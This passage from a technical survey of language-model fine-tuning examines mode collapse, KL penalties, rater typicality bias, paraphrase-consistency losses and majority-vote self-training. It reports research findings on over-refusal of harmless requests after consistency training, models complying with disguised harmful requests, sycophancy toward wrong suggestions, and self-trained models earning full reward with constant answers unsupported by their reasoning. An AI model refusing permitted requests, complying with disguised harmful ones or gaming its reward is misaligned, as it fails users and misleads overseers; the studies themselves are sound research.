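How much harm this does depends on why the raters split. If every rater is nearly indifferent, a model that always gives the first answer does little harm to anyone. If 55 percent strongly prefer the first answer and 45 percent strongly prefer the second, that model gives nearly half of users the answer they like less. The comparisons produce the same reward gap in both cases.

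### What the KL penalty preserves

The formula supports two opposite views of the KL penalty. One is that the penalty prevents collapse. The exponential is never zero, so every answer the reference model can give keeps some probability. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* that the penalty stops the probability of a valid option from becoming arbitrarily small.

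But the guaranteed minimum can be tiny. If the best and worst rewards differ by 1, an answer keeps at least exp(−1/β) of its reference probability. That fraction is about 1 in 22,000 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, the value TTRL uses, it has more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. The policy in the last row of the table still has full support, meaning that no answer has a probability of exactly zero, but in practice a user would never see the second answer.

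GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, take the opposite view. They ask which distribution a model would reach if training worked perfectly, and compare any two answers in it:

log( π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β.

If two answers have equal reference probabilities, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A model that has collapsed onto one answer may therefore have solved its training problem correctly. Reversing the direction of the divergence in the penalty doesn't reliably preserve variety, although it has a reputation for doing so.

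If the less common answer has the higher reward, β determines which answer is more likely. Suppose the second answer in the 60/40 example has the extra 0.2 reward. The two answers are then equally likely at β = 0.49. At higher β, where the penalty is stronger, the first answer remains more likely, while at β = 0.05 the second has a probability of 97 percent. The policy is balanced only near one value of β, and that value differs between pairs of answers.

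When two answers have equal rewards, the reward term cancels, and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. A correct answer that was 15 times as likely as another correct answer stays 15 times as likely at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure, because they call a policy diverse only if all its high-reward answers have high probability. To meet that definition, a model must raise the probability of the rarer correct answer, even though keeping the ratio unchanged loses nothing relative to the reference model.

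Dymetman works out this case for a verifier that marks each answer right or wrong. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with the wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the right ones scaled up in proportion. If the reference model gives right answer A 30 percent of the time, right answer B 20 percent and wrong answers 50 percent, the filtered model gives A 60 percent and B 40 percent. The ideal optimum is as varied among right answers as the reference model. Preference training doesn't protect this variety in the same way, because its rewards are graded and two good answers almost never score exactly the same.

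### Why training can miss the optimum

Training runs can collapse onto one answer even when the optimum doesn't. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended on a single number, usually 1, which the base model favored. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. The objective therefore cannot explain any run that ended on 2, and it can explain those that ended on 1 only if the base model already chose 1 almost every time.

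Dymetman argues that a real model may be unable to represent the filtered distribution. The demonstration uses sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 are valid. The model is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it cannot check the third token against the first. As β fell, the model's entropy dropped from about 3.1 nats to 0.04, compared with 2.0 for the filtered distribution. At β = 0.2, the three sequences that repeat a single token together had 97 percent of the probability. At β = 0.1, one of them had 97 percent.

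The bigram model's limits explain why it lost the other six valid sequences, but not why it dropped from three to one. A bigram model that copies the previous token can produce all three repeated sequences. It is as accurate as the collapsed model and stays closer to the reference, so it scores higher on the objective, but gradient ascent did not reach it. Dymetman also saw collapse at small β in a model that could represent the filtered distribution exactly, which again suggests that the path of training is responsible. But covering more of the filtered distribution would have lowered the bigram model's accuracy. The version that covered it best, by one standard measure, produced valid sequences only 39 percent of the time.

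GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the target. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks the good answer z with the highest reference probability and gives every good answer y the reward

r(z) + β [ log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ].

The last term cancels the reference probability of y at the optimum, so all good answers become equally likely. In the 1-or-2 task, many runs with MARA produced the two numbers almost equally often and still learned the format.

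MARA's benefit was less clear on open-ended requests. GX-Chen and colleagues used a reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on user conversations, then counted how many functionally distinct answers it gave. The average was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after ordinary GRPO training, and 4.14 or 4.62 with the two versions of MARA, with standard errors of about 0.25. A measure of variety based on meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193 with GRPO, and MARA did not bring it back up. GRPO had removed little variety in this test, so MARA had little to restore.

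### Raters' preference for familiar text

Even a perfect reward model would pass on the raters' own biases. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that one of these biases acts directly on diversity. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process, and tend to judge it more truthful. Zhang and colleagues call the corresponding tendency among raters typicality bias. They measure how typical a text is by its log probability under a base model and write the reward as

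r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x),

where r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which cancels.) Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp( r_true(x,y)/β ), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. Suppose two jokes are equally good and the reference model produces them 60 and 40 percent of the time. Without the bias, the split stays at 60/40. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the split becomes 69/31. If α is four times β, it becomes 88/12. The bias matters most when many answers are about equally good, as in creative writing, because little else separates them.

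Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the response that was more probable under the base model got the higher helpfulness score more often than expected by chance. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical had 42 to 47 percent higher odds of getting the better score. In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was also the more probable one in 54 to 62 percent of pairs, though GPT-4 did the rating in one of them.

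This is good evidence that ratings favor probable text, but weaker evidence that a bias is the cause. Of two equally correct responses, the more probable one may have been clearer, and the regression doesn't control for length.

The estimate also can't be put straight into the formula to get the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues measured average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. For responses of 200 tokens and β = 0.1, an α of 0.57 per token implies an exponent of about 1.03, not the 6.7 that direct substitution would give. An exponent of 1.03 can still matter, because whole responses differ enormously in probability. A pair one standard deviation apart differs in reward by about 0.35, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the probability of the more typical response relative to the other by more than 30.

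### Whether the variety is lost or suppressed

Zhang and colleagues also found a way to recover some of the variety without retraining. In their method, called verbalized sampling, the user asks, for example, for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of one joke. They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to whatever prompt it receives. It therefore answers a request for one joke with the stock joke, but gives a varied list when asked for a distribution.

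They tried this on poems, stories and jokes with models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, collecting 30 responses to each prompt. Diversity, measured as one minus the average similarity in meaning, was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with direct requests. Direct requests for the name of a US state mostly produced California and Texas. When asked for a distribution, Claude 4 Sonnet stated probabilities close to each state's frequency in a large body of web text.

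Part of the gain comes simply from asking for several answers at once. Human judges rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, just asking for a list produces nearly all of the improvement, but for poems and stories most of it appears only when the prompt also asks for probabilities.

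Much of the variety missing after preference training must be suppressed rather than lost, because a different prompt can bring it back. In a 70-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, verbalized sampling retained about two-thirds of the base model's diversity in poems, while direct requests retained about a quarter. The remaining third may be lost, or other prompts may recover it.

However, a model can produce a varied list even if its original probabilities have not survived. It writes the fifth joke with the first four already in its context, so it can avoid repeating them even if five separate requests would produce the same joke each time. Zhang and colleagues' theoretical argument assumes full collapse for every prompt, in which case repeated requests for a distribution would return the same list each time. Asking for a distribution also uses more computation, and smaller models sometimes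 write worse when they have to produce several candidates with probabilities. Someone who asks once and takes the answer doesn't benefit from any variety the model has kept but doesn't show.

### Collapse from maximizing reward

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame neither the penalty nor the raters, but the practice of maximizing average reward. In the average, each answer's reward counts in proportion to how often the model gives that answer. If every answer has its own adjustable score and training follows the ordinary policy gradient, then

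d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where aᵢ is the reward of answer i minus the current average reward. Of two answers with the same positive advantage, the more common one gets the larger update and pulls further ahead.

Suppose answers A and B are both right and have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, while C is wrong and has probability 0.2. If right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, the average reward is 0.8, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.2. The log of A's odds over B therefore grows at a rate of 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 0.04. Solving the equations shows that A's share of the right answers rises from 62.5 percent at the start to 79 percent when C's probability has fallen to 1 percent, and to 90 percent when it has fallen to 0.1 percent, even though A and B always earn the same reward.

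The feedback is real under one common way of training, but Sinha and colleagues' equation does not support their broader claim that this collapse is inevitable, whatever the exploration, regularization or algorithm. If every possible answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the answers' probabilities do not drift on average. Under natural policy gradient, the ratio of two answers' probabilities changes only if their rewards differ, so A and B would keep their original ratio. Adding a KL penalty changes the objective, and at its optimum equally rewarded answers have the same ratio as in the reference model.

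The correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by its current probability. This removes the advantage that common answers have, so the policy can settle where each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. In the example, A and B would each end at 50 percent and C at zero.

Making each answer's probability proportional to its reward works better for right-or-wrong rewards than for graded ones. If one answer has a reward of 1 and 99 mediocre ones have 0.1 each, the best answer gets only 9 percent of the probability. The method also suits preference training poorly, because Bradley–Terry rewards are meaningful only as differences. Adding 10 to every reward changes no comparison between answers, but it makes their probabilities nearly equal.

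The version for language models, IPS-GRPO, estimates an answer's probability from its frequency in the sampled group. Sinha and colleagues tested it on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions each, and measured what share of the solutions the trained model could produce. Replacing GRPO with IPS-GRPO raised that share from 16 to 44 percent on causal puzzles, from 32 to 90 percent on reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 10 to 61 percent on logic puzzles. The comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it is unclear how much of this variety GRPO had removed. The result also depended on group size. On the causal puzzles, the share was 44 percent with groups of 16 and 26 percent with groups of 32, with other settings unchanged.

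Their results for drug design are harder to trust. On a task called ALL-AMIDE, the standard method REINVENT failed to find 100 high-scoring molecules within 5,000 evaluations, while their method needed 773. But when GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task with the same name and threshold, it needed about 1,430. Either the two setups differ or REINVENT performed unusually poorly in their later comparison.

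### Diversity and training accuracy

Wang and colleagues studied the trade-off between diversity and accuracy in a setting small enough to analyze. They trained a one-layer Transformer to find paths between pairs of nodes in a 100-node network, first on sample paths and then with a reward of 1 for each valid path it produced. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100 percent accuracy on the training pairs, but its paths kept getting less varied afterward until it produced only one for each pair. Further training lowered its accuracy on new pairs.

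Once invalid steps have zero probability, the policy's expected distance from an even spread over the valid steps provably never decreases. Every path now earns the same reward, so the average update is zero, but each individual update still makes whichever path the model happened to sample more likely. These random changes accumulate, as they do when a model repeatedly copies a finite sample of its own answers. GRPO would not have this problem, because it makes no reward-driven update when every sample is right.

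With a KL penalty, the model kept many paths per pair but did not reach full training accuracy, and a stronger penalty gave more variety and less accuracy. The ideal optimum has a milder trade-off. If a fraction A of the reference model's answers are right, Dymetman's formula for the fraction that are right at the optimum is

A·exp(1/β) / ( 1 − A + A·exp(1/β) ).

For a reference model that is right half the time, this is 90 percent at β = 0.45 and 99.995 percent at β = 0.1, and the ratios among right answers are the same in both cases. In theory, then, a weaker penalty would raise accuracy without reducing variety among right answers. In Wang and colleagues' experiments it did reduce that variety, presumably because the penalty was also limiting the random drift.

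How much the penalty reduces accuracy also depends on the reference model. At β = 0.45, starting from a reference model that is right 10 percent of the time gives 51 percent accuracy at the optimum, compared with 90 percent for the one that is right half the time. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude from their own analysis that the penalty helps a capable base model keep its variety but can stop a weak one from learning.

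## Training experiments with paraphrase and prompt-invariance losses

Sadanandan and Behzadan fine-tuned the medical model MedGemma-4B using only the symmetric KL loss between its yes/no distributions for two wordings of a question about the same X-ray. They expected the model to converge on the correct answers as it became consistent. After one pass through the training data, it answered "Yes" to every question. Its accuracy fell from 84 percent to about 50 percent, the share of test questions for which "Yes" was correct.

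This is input-insensitive collapse, which is possible because any constant output has zero loss. A model that answered correctly under both wordings would also have zero loss, so the loss alone doesn't explain why training led to a constant answer instead. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that a constant answer is easier to learn because the model no longer has to use the image. They don't report how often the original model answered "Yes", so training may only have exaggerated an existing tendency.

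Their repair adds a term for accuracy to the KL loss:

−λ [ log p(y) + log p′(y) ].

Here y is the correct answer, p and p′ are the distributions for the two wordings, and λ is 1. In preliminary runs, a larger λ gave less consistency and a smaller one risked partial collapse. After training on 500 labeled pairs, the model flipped its answer on 7 of the 158 test questions (4.4 percent), down from 23 (14.6 percent). Accuracy went from 84.2 percent (133 correct) to 82.3 percent (130 correct), which is not a significant change. The model answered "Yes" 76 times and "No" 82 times, close to the correct split of 79 each. On 250 questions about X-rays from a Spanish dataset, flips fell from 13.6 to 7.8 percent and accuracy rose from 66.4 to 69.4 percent.

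The balanced answers show that the model no longer ignored the image, but 158 questions are too few to show that its accuracy did not fall. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, as Sadanandan and Behzadan did in their significance test, the 95 percent interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 6. They also did not measure calibration. The accuracy term is a log loss, which in principle discourages false certainty, but a model trained three times on the same 500 pairs can still become overconfident by memorizing them.

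The experiment also lacks a model trained on the accuracy term alone. A model that learns the correct answer under both wordings becomes consistent without any penalty for inconsistency, so it's unclear how much the KL term contributed.

### Varied templates and consistency penalties

A larger comparison suggests that such penalties often add little. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from types of task not covered in training. Each dataset came with several human-written templates for phrasing its questions.

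The simplest method was to train on all the templates with the ordinary loss. A second method, PPCL (prompt perturbation consistency learning), adds a penalty:

L = L₁ + L₂ + λ · JS(p, p′).

L₁ and L₂ are the ordinary losses for the correct answer under two wordings, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two output distributions. A third method, CoIN, trains the model's internal representations to be more similar for two wordings of the same example and less similar for different examples.

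Training on varied templates raised scores most on the templates where the models had done worst. Sadrieh and Štefánik scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with a reference answer. When each training batch used a single template, the score under the worst template rose from 0.210 to 0.363 for the smaller Llama model and from 0.308 to 0.449 for the smaller Qwen model. PPCL and CoIN mostly matched these simpler methods or did worse, although CoIN had the best average on the larger Qwen model. After every kind of training, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40 to 57 percent of performance.

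PPCL's gains did not carry over to new tasks. On the kinds of task in the training data, it brought the Llama models' output distributions closer together than any other method did, but on new tasks the smaller Llama model was less consistent with PPCL than with any other method that used several templates. Plain training on varied templates had already reduced the divergence on familiar tasks two- to fivefold, so there was little left for the penalty to reduce. Better tuning might narrow the difference, since Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned PPCL's penalty weight on only two of the models and did not tune CoIN's.

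Sadrieh used the same models and tasks to test a different remedy, gradient merging. When a batch contains several wordings of one example, each wording produces its own proposed change to the model's weights. For 57 percent of the weights in the smaller Llama model, at least two wordings produced changes in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages these changes, so they partly cancel. For each weight, gradient merging picks the direction with the larger total and averages only the changes in that direction.

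On the two small models, merging roughly halved the variance of an example's score across templates. It also gave the best average score on the smaller Qwen model, but reduced accuracy somewhat on the smaller Llama model. The advantage disappeared on the two larger models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources by training only a small set of added weights.

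The variance measure leaves out examples that the model gets wrong under every template, because consistent failure shouldn't count as robustness. But this means that an example that goes from right under half the templates to wrong under all of them drops out of the measure, which can lower the average variance. Sadrieh inspected six especially unstable examples from a commonsense test. After merging, the model's answer to four of them no longer changed with the template, and one of those four answers was wrong. A fall in this variance is therefore an improvement only if average accuracy holds up.

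Sadrieh also found that making internal representations more alike does not by itself make a model robust. Across methods, accuracy tended to be higher when the model's representations of prompts, measured before it answered, grouped different wordings of the same example together. But when Sadrieh changed CoIN to train for this grouping directly, the grouping became much stronger without improving performance, and the smaller Qwen model's score fell by 4.4 points.

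The two studies differ on the best way to arrange the templates. One-template batches did best on the small models in the joint study, whereas random mixing gave the highest average on three of the four models in Sadrieh's. Their results also differ for PPCL on the larger Llama model, where Sadrieh found it best on every measure. The ranking of methods thus depends on details of the setup, but varied templates helped in both studies.

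Neither study's main comparison includes calibration or the entropy of the answers. Good scores on unfamiliar tasks rule out a model that gives everyone the same answer, but not within-prompt collapse. Sadrieh's tests could not have detected such collapse because they used only the model's most probable output for each prompt.

### Training for agreement without labels

All these models were trained with correct labels, which kept their answers dependent on the inputs. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati et al., 2025) trains a model without correct labels. It gives the model each question in 4 to 15 wordings. If more than half of the wordings produce the same answer, that answer becomes the target for all of them; otherwise the method skips the question. A second loss term moves the model's output distributions for wordings that produce uncertain or minority answers toward those for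 wordings that confidently produce the majority answer.

Across 11 classification datasets, the average chance that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave the same answer to two wordings rose from 66.9 to 78.5 percent. Its average F1 score, which combines how many cases a model finds with how often it is right about them, rose from 47.5 to 56.5. A Llama model of similar size gained 14.2 points in agreement and 8.0 in F1. Nearly all of Qwen's improvement came from the majority target. Without the second term, its agreement rose by 11.7 points instead of 11.6, and its F1 by 8.4 instead of 8.9.

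These results are evidence against the idea that label-free training must make a model give the same answer to every question. Hejabi and colleagues looked for this collapse in the Qwen model's internal representations just before it answered. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the distance between the averages for the two correct answers grew from 0.028 to 0.032, while the spread around each average shrank from 0.022 to 0.018. The representations of different wordings became more alike, but those of different questions remained distinct. An older label-free method, swarm distillation, uses the model's answer distribution for each wording as a training target for the others. It didn't cause collapse in their tests either, though it slightly lowered agreement.

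However, Hejabi and colleagues chose among versions of the model by F1 score on labeled validation data, which could have screened out a collapsed version.

On the three datasets where its majority answers had been least reliable, the Qwen model became more consistent but not noticeably more accurate. In one of them, WiC, the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The model's agreement rose from 85.0 to 87.0 percent, while its F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. A model could get scores like these by nearly always giving the same one of the two possible answers, and Qwen's scores were already similar before the consistency training.

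Hejabi and colleagues did not evaluate calibration, which is especially important for their method because it turns even a bare majority into a target with 100 percent probability. If eight of 15 wordings produce "yes", training pushes the model toward being certain of "yes" under all 15.

Agreement between answers also shows only that they match on the quantity being compared. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, used GRPO to train a one-billion-parameter model to give equally informative advice to men and women. They measured how informative each answer was by the entropy of the symbols in its text. The reward favored high entropy and a small difference between the answers to the male and female versions of a question.

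Before training, the average entropy for job questions was 4.56 bits for men and 4.62 for women, not a significant difference (p = 0.07). After training, both averages were 4.56. This entropy depends only on how often symbols occur, not on what the text means. If the symbols are letters, as values near 4.5 bits suggest, "nurse" and "pilot" have the same entropy because each has five different letters. A model that recommended nursing to every woman and flying to every man could therefore score as perfectly consistent.

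Despite its name, the measure is not the policy's entropy either, and it cannot show whether the model now gives fewer distinct recommendations. Prabhune and colleagues did not test calibration. Their figures give little evidence that the advice became either more consistent or more uniform.

### Training models to ignore irrelevant cues

The consistency training that Irpan and colleagues use against added cues comes in two forms. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) reuses the model's answers to clean prompts as targets. Activation consistency training (ACT) matches internal activations instead, by minimizing the average of

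‖ h(cued prompt) − h₀(clean prompt) ‖²

over the model's layers and the final stretch of text that the two prompts share. Here h stands for the internal activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the original model.

In both methods, the targets come from a fixed copy of the model and differ from prompt to prompt, so a constant output does not minimize the loss. MedGemma's loss lacked this protection.

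Irpan and colleagues first checked that activations were a sensible target. They had Gemma 2 2B answer questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and overwrote its activations with those from the clean versions. The model resisted the suggestion 86 percent of the time, up from 49 percent. They then trained five models in separate runs, some against sycophancy and others against harmful requests in disguise. The table gives percentages for two of the models, and each figure in the last two columns is the average of two tests:

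| Model | Resists a wrong suggestion | MMLU accuracy | Complies with disguised harmful requests | Answers harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, untrained | 67.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| with ACT | 80.1 | 83.3 | 47.5 | 97.1 |
| with BCT | 79.5 | 82.3 | 14.7 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 86.0 | 90.3 | 57.5 | 93.8 |
| with ACT | 86.7 | 87.8 | 38.1 | 88.3 |
| with BCT | 89.2 | 89.1 | 5.7 | 75.5 |

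In the sycophancy tests, Gemma resisted more wrong suggestions after training and lost no accuracy on ordinary questions. Gemini had less room to improve and became slightly less accurate. However, the users in these tests always suggested a wrong answer, so a model that ignored every suggestion would do just as well as one that weighed them properly. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned to ignore too much and that their tests were not exhaustive.

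The refusals show one way this can happen. After BCT, Gemini answered 73 percent of the harmless requests in one test, down from 98 percent. Even with just 105 prompts, the drop is far too large to be chance. It would be smaller in everyday use, though, because the prompts were all written to resemble harmful ones.

The choice of training data probably explains this problem. Irpan and colleagues kept only cases in which the model refused the plain request and complied with the disguised one. Refusal was therefore the right response to every disguised prompt in training, and the model had no way to learn that a role-play or an elaborate framing can also contain an innocent request. They expect that adding such innocent requests would reduce the problem. They also note that some BCT settings caused fewer refusals but gave weaker protection.

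The researchers did not measure the variety or calibration of the answers. When they read the refusals, they found that the ACT model's gave more explanation and more often played along without giving harmful information. They speculate that BCT lowers the entropy of responses because it trains on specific wording.

Training on internal activations can do more harm in benign cases than BCT does, although ACT had a smaller effect on harmless requests. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds two methods of this kind, one matching attention patterns (AttCT) and one matching activations inside the feed-forward layers (MLPCT). In one test, the prompt contained innocuous biographical facts about a historical or fictional figure, which can lead a model to adopt that figure's identity and values. BCT and MLPCT both eliminated this effect across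 44 figures, but MLPCT also degraded the model's alignment in benign cases, which BCT preserved. AttCT did not degrade alignment in those cases but gave only partial protection.

BCT had side effects of its own when Gautam and colleagues tried it on Gemma 3 27B. In one experiment, the model's replies sounded increasingly distressed as users kept rejecting its answers. BCT cut the average distress score from 4.50 to 0.54 on a ten-point scale, but it also raised the rate at which the model complied with harmful requests from 49 to 87 percent. Gautam and colleagues attribute this to the model having learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is appropriate when a user is merely dissatisfied but not when the user wants something dangerous. Scores on MMLU and a conversation benchmark, used to measure general ability, barely changed, so such benchmarks would not have revealed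 the problem.

BCT on disguised harmful requests also more than halved the model's susceptibility to users' suggestions, which the training had not targeted. Oddly, it did not reduce compliance with harmful requests, which went from 49 to 51 percent. Irpan and colleagues had reduced compliance from 76 to 11 percent with the same method, model and benchmark, so the protection seems to depend heavily on the training data or other details.

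### Choosing which prompts to pair

All these methods require deciding beforehand which prompts should get the same answer. Sadrieh checked every template by hand and removed those that changed the task, such as one that turned a sentence-completion exercise into a question about its topic. For PPCL and CoIN, Sadrieh also kept only templates whose expected answers matched on every example, which is a strong safeguard but requires labels.

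Without such a check, a difference in meaning can be mistaken for a difference in style. In one part of their analysis, Sadanandan and Behzadan treat "Is there evidence of mass?" and "Can you see a tumor?" as formal and casual versions of one question. But a mass can also be an abscess, so a model should give "yes" a lower probability for the second question. A consistency loss on this pair would train the model to treat "mass" and "tumor" as synonyms.

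Prabhune and colleagues argue that a model's answers should vary with a user's personal details only when they are relevant, as pregnancy is to medical advice. They trained on questions about jobs and investments, where a user's gender usually shouldn't matter. The benchmark they used also pairs male and female versions of health questions, for which the best answer may well depend on gender.

The same internal feature can make a model answer paraphrases inconsistently and help it distinguish questions with different meanings. Sadanandan and Behzadan found a feature inside MedGemma that helped flip its answer between two wordings of a question about fluid around the lungs. When they reversed the feature's change, the model went back to its original answer. But in a test on one X-ray, the same feature was strongly active when the model was asked whether a collapsed lung was present and inactive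 when it was asked whether one could be ruled out. The model needs to distinguish these questions because they have opposite answers.

Suppose a model assigns a 90 percent probability to "yes" on one question and 10 percent on its opposite. These answers are coherent, but a loss that treats the questions as paraphrases penalizes them by 1.76 nats, while a model that assigns 50 percent to both receives no penalty. The loss would work as intended if it compared "yes" on one question with "no" on the other, but the developer would first have to recognize that the questions are opposites.

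## Training experiments with a model's own answers as labels

A paraphrase loss depends on someone deciding which prompts belong together. TTRL, which uses the majority-vote reward, avoids that decision by comparing a model's answers to a single prompt. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions of a benchmark without its answer key and then scored them on the same questions. For each question, training repeats four steps:

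1. The model writes 64 responses.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and takes the most frequent one as the label.
3. The program keeps 32 of the responses and gives a reward of 1 to those that match the label and 0 to the others.
4. GRPO updates the model's weights to make the rewarded responses more likely.

The next round uses new responses from the updated model, so the labels can change during training. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, training ran for 80 rounds. The table gives the percentage of single responses that were correct before and after training:

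| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark, its scores on the others rose too.

The model also did more than learn to repeat its most common answers. Before training, a majority vote over 64 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4 percent of MATH-500, so a model that always gave those answers would score 66.4. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that after training, single responses scored much higher than that, and the majority vote was right on 85.2 percent. The equations for a single question cannot explain this, because the leading answer never changes in them.

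Part of the early gain may come from learning to format answers correctly. When Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with true labels, the share of responses with a readable final answer rose from 67 to 84 percent in the first eight steps. Training with majority-vote labels can teach this as well as training with true labels, since a response without a readable answer never matches the label.

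A wrong label also does less damage than it seems to. Suppose four of 16 responses share a wrong answer, one is right, and the other eleven each give a different wrong answer. The majority label is wrong, so the program rewards the four matching responses and not the right one. But the other eleven correctly get zero. On problems that Qwen3-1.7B-Base sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, Wilson and colleagues found that only 7.5 percent of responses received a different reward than the true label would have given.

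### When the answers collapse

Longer training can destroy the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems. They tested it on competition problems outside those sets. With two of the training sets, the model's best scores roughly matched those from training with true labels. With the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as with true labels, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training with true labels kept improving the model. Accuracy also collapsed with one of the other sets, MATH, when training continued beyond two passes through the data.

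The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question. Entropy measures miss this kind of input-insensitive collapse. A constant answer earns the full reward, just as a constant "Yes" satisfied the paraphrase loss that Sadanandan and Behzadan used. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping early, but they use a small set of labeled problems to choose the stopping point.

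In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with the majority-vote reward. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps to a constant answer of 0. At step 846, it correctly worked out that a sucrose solution of a given strength needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. In another problem, it correctly derived the maximum speed of a wheel under a torque τ₀ and a friction of k times its speed as τ₀/k, but again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because every other response to the same problem also ended in 0.

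The model could evidently still solve these problems, so the collapse meant that its final answer no longer followed from its reasoning. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was working well.

Training can also stall without reaching this extreme. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 and tracked the majority ratio, the share of responses to a problem that give its most common answer. This ratio rose much faster with majority labels than with true labels. GRPO learns little when nearly all responses to a problem agree. Accuracy improved from 7.5 to 22.1 percent but leveled off around step 125, soon after the ratio reached its maximum.

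With true labels, accuracy reached 62.7 percent, but this is a ceiling rather than a fair comparison because the model was trained on the answers to the test problems. Yang and colleagues tried to delay unanimity by giving less weight to problems with few distinct answers, and combined this with a better voting method. The full method scored 23.5 percent on AIME, an improvement of less than half a problem on a 30-problem test.

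### Which models collapse

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a formal account of when majority labels can be trusted. The best evidence so far comes from comparing models. Rahman and colleagues trained models with majority voting, and only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics, kept improving. It improved on both mathematics and science problems. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed on science, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on mathematics while its reward rose.

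Zuo and colleagues raised the same Llama model's MATH-500 score from 43.9 to 61.6 percent, but they trained and tested on the same problems. Rahman and colleagues trained on one set and tested on others. The two results need not conflict, because a model can become more accurate on the problems it has voted on without getting better at mathematics in general.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that low faithfulness, meaning that a model's correct answers often come with reasoning that does not support them, predicts failure better than low diversity does. When they trained models on eight problems with true labels, the Llama model's reasoning stayed more varied than that of the Qwen models, but it improved less on other problems. It reached its maximum reward after only 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. OpenAI's o3 model judged that Llama's correct answers more often came with reasoning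 that did not support them.

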